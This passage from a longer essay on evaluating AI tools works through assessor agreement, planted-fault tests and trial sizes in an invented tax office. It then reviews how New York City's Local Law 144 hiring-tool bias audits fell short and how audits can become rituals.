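In many of these studies, each participant tries a tool alone on a public dataset, often about lending or reoffending. The participants may be students or the researchers' own colleagues. Such a study can show whether people understand the tool, but not whether their managers would give them time to use it or whether anyone would act on what they found.

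Usability can even conflict with effectiveness. Makers often want a tool to fit into existing routines, although its purpose may be to change them. For example, a form that an assessor can complete in ten minutes without speaking to a clerk is very usable, but it may leave the assessor's routine unchanged.

Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down a theory of change, the steps by which a tool should produce its benefit, and test each step if they can. In the invented office, the steps would be that the assessor interviews the clerks and learns that the assistant cites repealed rules, the head orders a repair, and fewer letters go out with wrong deadlines. If the number of wrong deadlines doesn't fall, the office can check whether the clerks mentioned the repealed rules and whether the vendor repaired the assistant.

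### Whether two evaluators agree

Reliability is the easiest of the three to test. Suppose two assessors separately grade the invented office on the Carnegie Mellon matrix, which has 82 grades. To keep the example simple, the table records only whether each grade is Lagging, the lowest level.

| | Second assessor: Lagging | Second assessor: higher |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: Lagging** | 4 | 4 |
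| **First assessor: higher** | 4 | 70 |

The assessors agree on 74 of the 82 grades, or 90%. But most of that agreement would occur by chance. If each had given out eight Lagging grades at random, they would still have agreed on (8/82)² + (74/82)² ≈ 82% of the grades. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

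Here it is (0.9024 − 0.8239) / (1 − 0.8239) ≈ 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Half the faults on each assessor's list are missing from the other's. Both assessors would still give the office an overall rating of 2, because a single Lagging grade is enough for that. Someone who compared only the overall ratings would think the assessors agreed perfectly.

For a fair test, each assessor should conduct their own interviews. If both grade the same transcripts, the office won't notice differences that come from how they ask questions. They should also assess several systems, because people who agree about a very badly run project may disagree about an average one.

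### Planting known faults

Two assessors can agree and both be wrong. To find out how much they miss, someone else can plant known faults in a copy of the system and its records. In the invented office, the IT staff plant 20. For example, they put a repealed rule back into the search index, disconnect the off switch, and delete the approval for a change to the instructions. The assessors know there are planted faults, but not how many or where.

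They find 14 of the 20, or 70%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the process may miss anywhere from about one in seven such faults to about half.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose the assessors found 21 faults that nobody had planted. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 21/0.70 = 30 in all, and about nine are still undiscovered. The two ends of the interval give totals of 25 and 44. The true total may well be higher, because the IT staff could plant only faults they had thought of.

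The office also needs to know whether a simpler method would have done as well. A second team, using only the office's old checklist, finds nine of the same 20 faults. Seven faults turn up only with the new process and two only with the checklist. The exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, so 20 faults are too few to show that the new process is better. The first team may also just be more skilled. The office also needs to count both teams' false alarms, since a team that called everything a fault would find all 20.

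### Measuring the effect on systems

Finding a fault helps only if someone fixes it. A randomised trial could measure the combined effect of finding and fixing faults by assigning some teams to use the process and others to carry on as usual, then having the same outsiders inspect every team's system. The researchers shouldn't rely on the teams' own lists of faults, because teams that use the process will look harder and find more, which would make their systems seem worse.

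Such a trial has to be large. If half of all systems normally have a serious fault after six months, and the process would reduce this to 30%, researchers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A national government might have that many AI projects, but a tax office doesn't. Berman and colleagues point out further difficulties: people in the comparison group may pick up the process from coworkers, and the tools and the way teams work may change during the study.

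Asking people whether the process helped would be much easier, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. Today's tools may not cause the same slowdown, but people who have worked hard on an evaluation could misjudge its benefits in the same way.

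Deng and colleagues' review found hardly any controlled experiments in the field. Kim and colleagues have only piloted their framework and say it still needs long-term and large-scale studies.

A small organisation can at least follow up its recommendations. Public auditors already do this outside AI. For example, the New York City Comptroller's *Follow-Up Audit on the Equal Employment Practices Commission’s Compliance* (2025) followed up three recommendations from earlier work. Six months after its evaluation, the invented office could list which recommendations it had carried out, what proof it had, and whether errors had fallen. It should compare this list with its record of what it had already planned to do. Otherwise, the evaluation would get credit for repairs that the vendor had already scheduled.

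### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, to which Lam and colleagues applied their method, shows what can happen when a government requires an evaluation. Since July 2023, the law has made employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool.

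The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects a group divided by its highest rate for any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

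**Employers have a lot of discretion.** For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, much as job applicants would. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs are exempt. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore disagree about whether they need an audit.

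Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Most employers in their sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the share could differ among other employers.

Employers may also have published mainly good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, although auditors told the same research group that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. This can be rational, because the maximum fine for a violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and publishing a low ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

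**Auditors struggled to get good data.** For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Employers had to arrange the audits, but their software vendors often held the data and were reluctant to share it. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another auditor's client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent.

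**The required measure can look good when nobody knows how the tool treats applicants.** Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants, and some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, which will make any tool look roughly fair. The rules also let employers pool their data, so an employer's audit might include few or none of its own applicants.

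In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40/120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like these. The figure drops to 28% if the people with missing data resemble the other applicants.

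The audits weren't very reliable either. Fifty-four percent contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the law compares each group with the one with the highest selection rate. Auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently. Auditors who disagree about how to calculate a simple ratio are unlikely to agree on whether a team considered a "sufficient number" of alternatives.

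**Enforcement was weak.** DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% went to the wrong place. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

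That comparison amounts to an unplanned reliability test, and the department did badly. According to DLA Piper, the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money and staff and is enforcing the law more aggressively in general. For hiring tools, it will still need to make sure that complaints arrive.

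None of this shows whether the law reduced discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which took part in the interviews with auditors, concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. The evidence that the auditing system failed is strong, but nobody measured how fair hiring was before and after the law. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 with one from 2024. Many reports lacked basic details such as the tool's version, so a better ratio could mean a fairer tool or just different data.

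The law did have some effects. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to document their AI systems. Dropping the tools helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are less biased.

### When evaluation becomes a ritual

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, gives a general account of such failures and describes audits as "rituals of verification". Power argued that audits had spread through public life without much evidence that they worked. Auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of its work. The organisation then produces whatever the auditors can check, and either carries on as before or changes its work to suit the audit.

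The same can easily happen in AI evaluation. The invented tax office could fill in its matrix, publish its report and hold monthly meetings without improving a single letter. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Such audits may be worse than having no audit. Ojewale and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which an audit gives false assurance. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) say in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that unverifiable claims to have passed an audit may make bias and harm worse.

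One remedy is to publish the reports. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores only because the reports were public. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) adds that secrecy stops people from learning what a good audit looks like. But published reports can still be hard to find. New York's rules require employers to post a summary clearly in the employment section of their websites, but employers interpreted this differently and sometimes ignored it. Some also replaced the previous year's report with the new one. Groves and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues both recommend that a public body collect all the reports in one place.

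Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, and an oversight body could discipline lenient ones. Several US states are working on ways to approve evaluators. Groves and colleagues suggest a body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. But an accredited auditor who calculates the same ratio from the same incomplete data will get the same result, so the criteria have to improve too.

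Changing who is liable for what may matter more. Under New York's law, an employer with a bad audit result may be safer if it doesn't disclose it. Legislators could raise the penalty for withholding an audit, or give employers legal protection for the results they disclose. This protection should last only while the employer repairs the fault, so that it can't publish bad results every year without changing anything.

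The best evidence that an ineffective audit process can be fixed comes from outside AI. Wright and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

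The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. A chimney is also easier to recheck than an AI system, since anyone with the right equipment can measure the smoke again. But the experiment supports the conclusion of *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) that audits are unlikely to make anyone accountable without well-designed institutions around them. It also shows that governments can test such institutions in a randomised trial before making them permanent.

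An organisation can reduce the risk that evaluation becomes a ritual, without any new law, by starting before it signs a contract. The invented office could spend an afternoon asking three clerks which letters take them longest and whether better templates would help. This would cost a few hundred euros and could save the office the expense of a full evaluation.

### Who can afford to evaluate

A full evaluation costs much more. Suppose two tax lawyers each read 2,000 replies, half of them written with the assistant and half without, at three minutes per reply. That takes 200 hours, or 20,000 euros at 100 euros an hour. The invented office's test was worth 82,000 euros, which justifies this cost.

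A town with a tenth as many letters would get about a tenth of the benefit, or 8,200 euros, but it would have to test just as many replies to get an equally precise error rate. On these figures, the test wouldn't be worth the money for the town. Kim and colleagues note that many organisations can't afford to design their own assurance process either. A free public framework saves them the design work, but they still pay for the interviews and the testing.

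Ten such towns could share one test for 2,000 euros each. As with New York's pooled audits, a good average could hide a problem, such as one town where clerks send every draft unread, so each town should contribute 100 of its own letters and see its own results. A sample of 100 is too small to tell an error rate of 4% from one of 6%, but it would probably reveal one of 20%.

Some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed earned more from helping clients with data and governance than from audits. An auditor who hopes to sell such services has a reason to keep the client happy, and US law bars auditors of public companies from selling those companies certain other services. But a strict ban could make AI audits more expensive, since auditors would have to live on audit fees alone. It could also make the audits worse, because one auditor needed to work closely with clients on their data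 to audit them properly.

If each organisation pays for its own evaluation, the people served by small organisations will get less protection. A taxpayer who loses the right to appeal is harmed just as much in a small town as in a big city, although the town has less to gain from testing. This is a good reason for the vendor or the national government to pay for the tests that every office needs, such as checking whether the assistant finds the right tax rule. Each town would then only need to check how its own clerks use the drafts.
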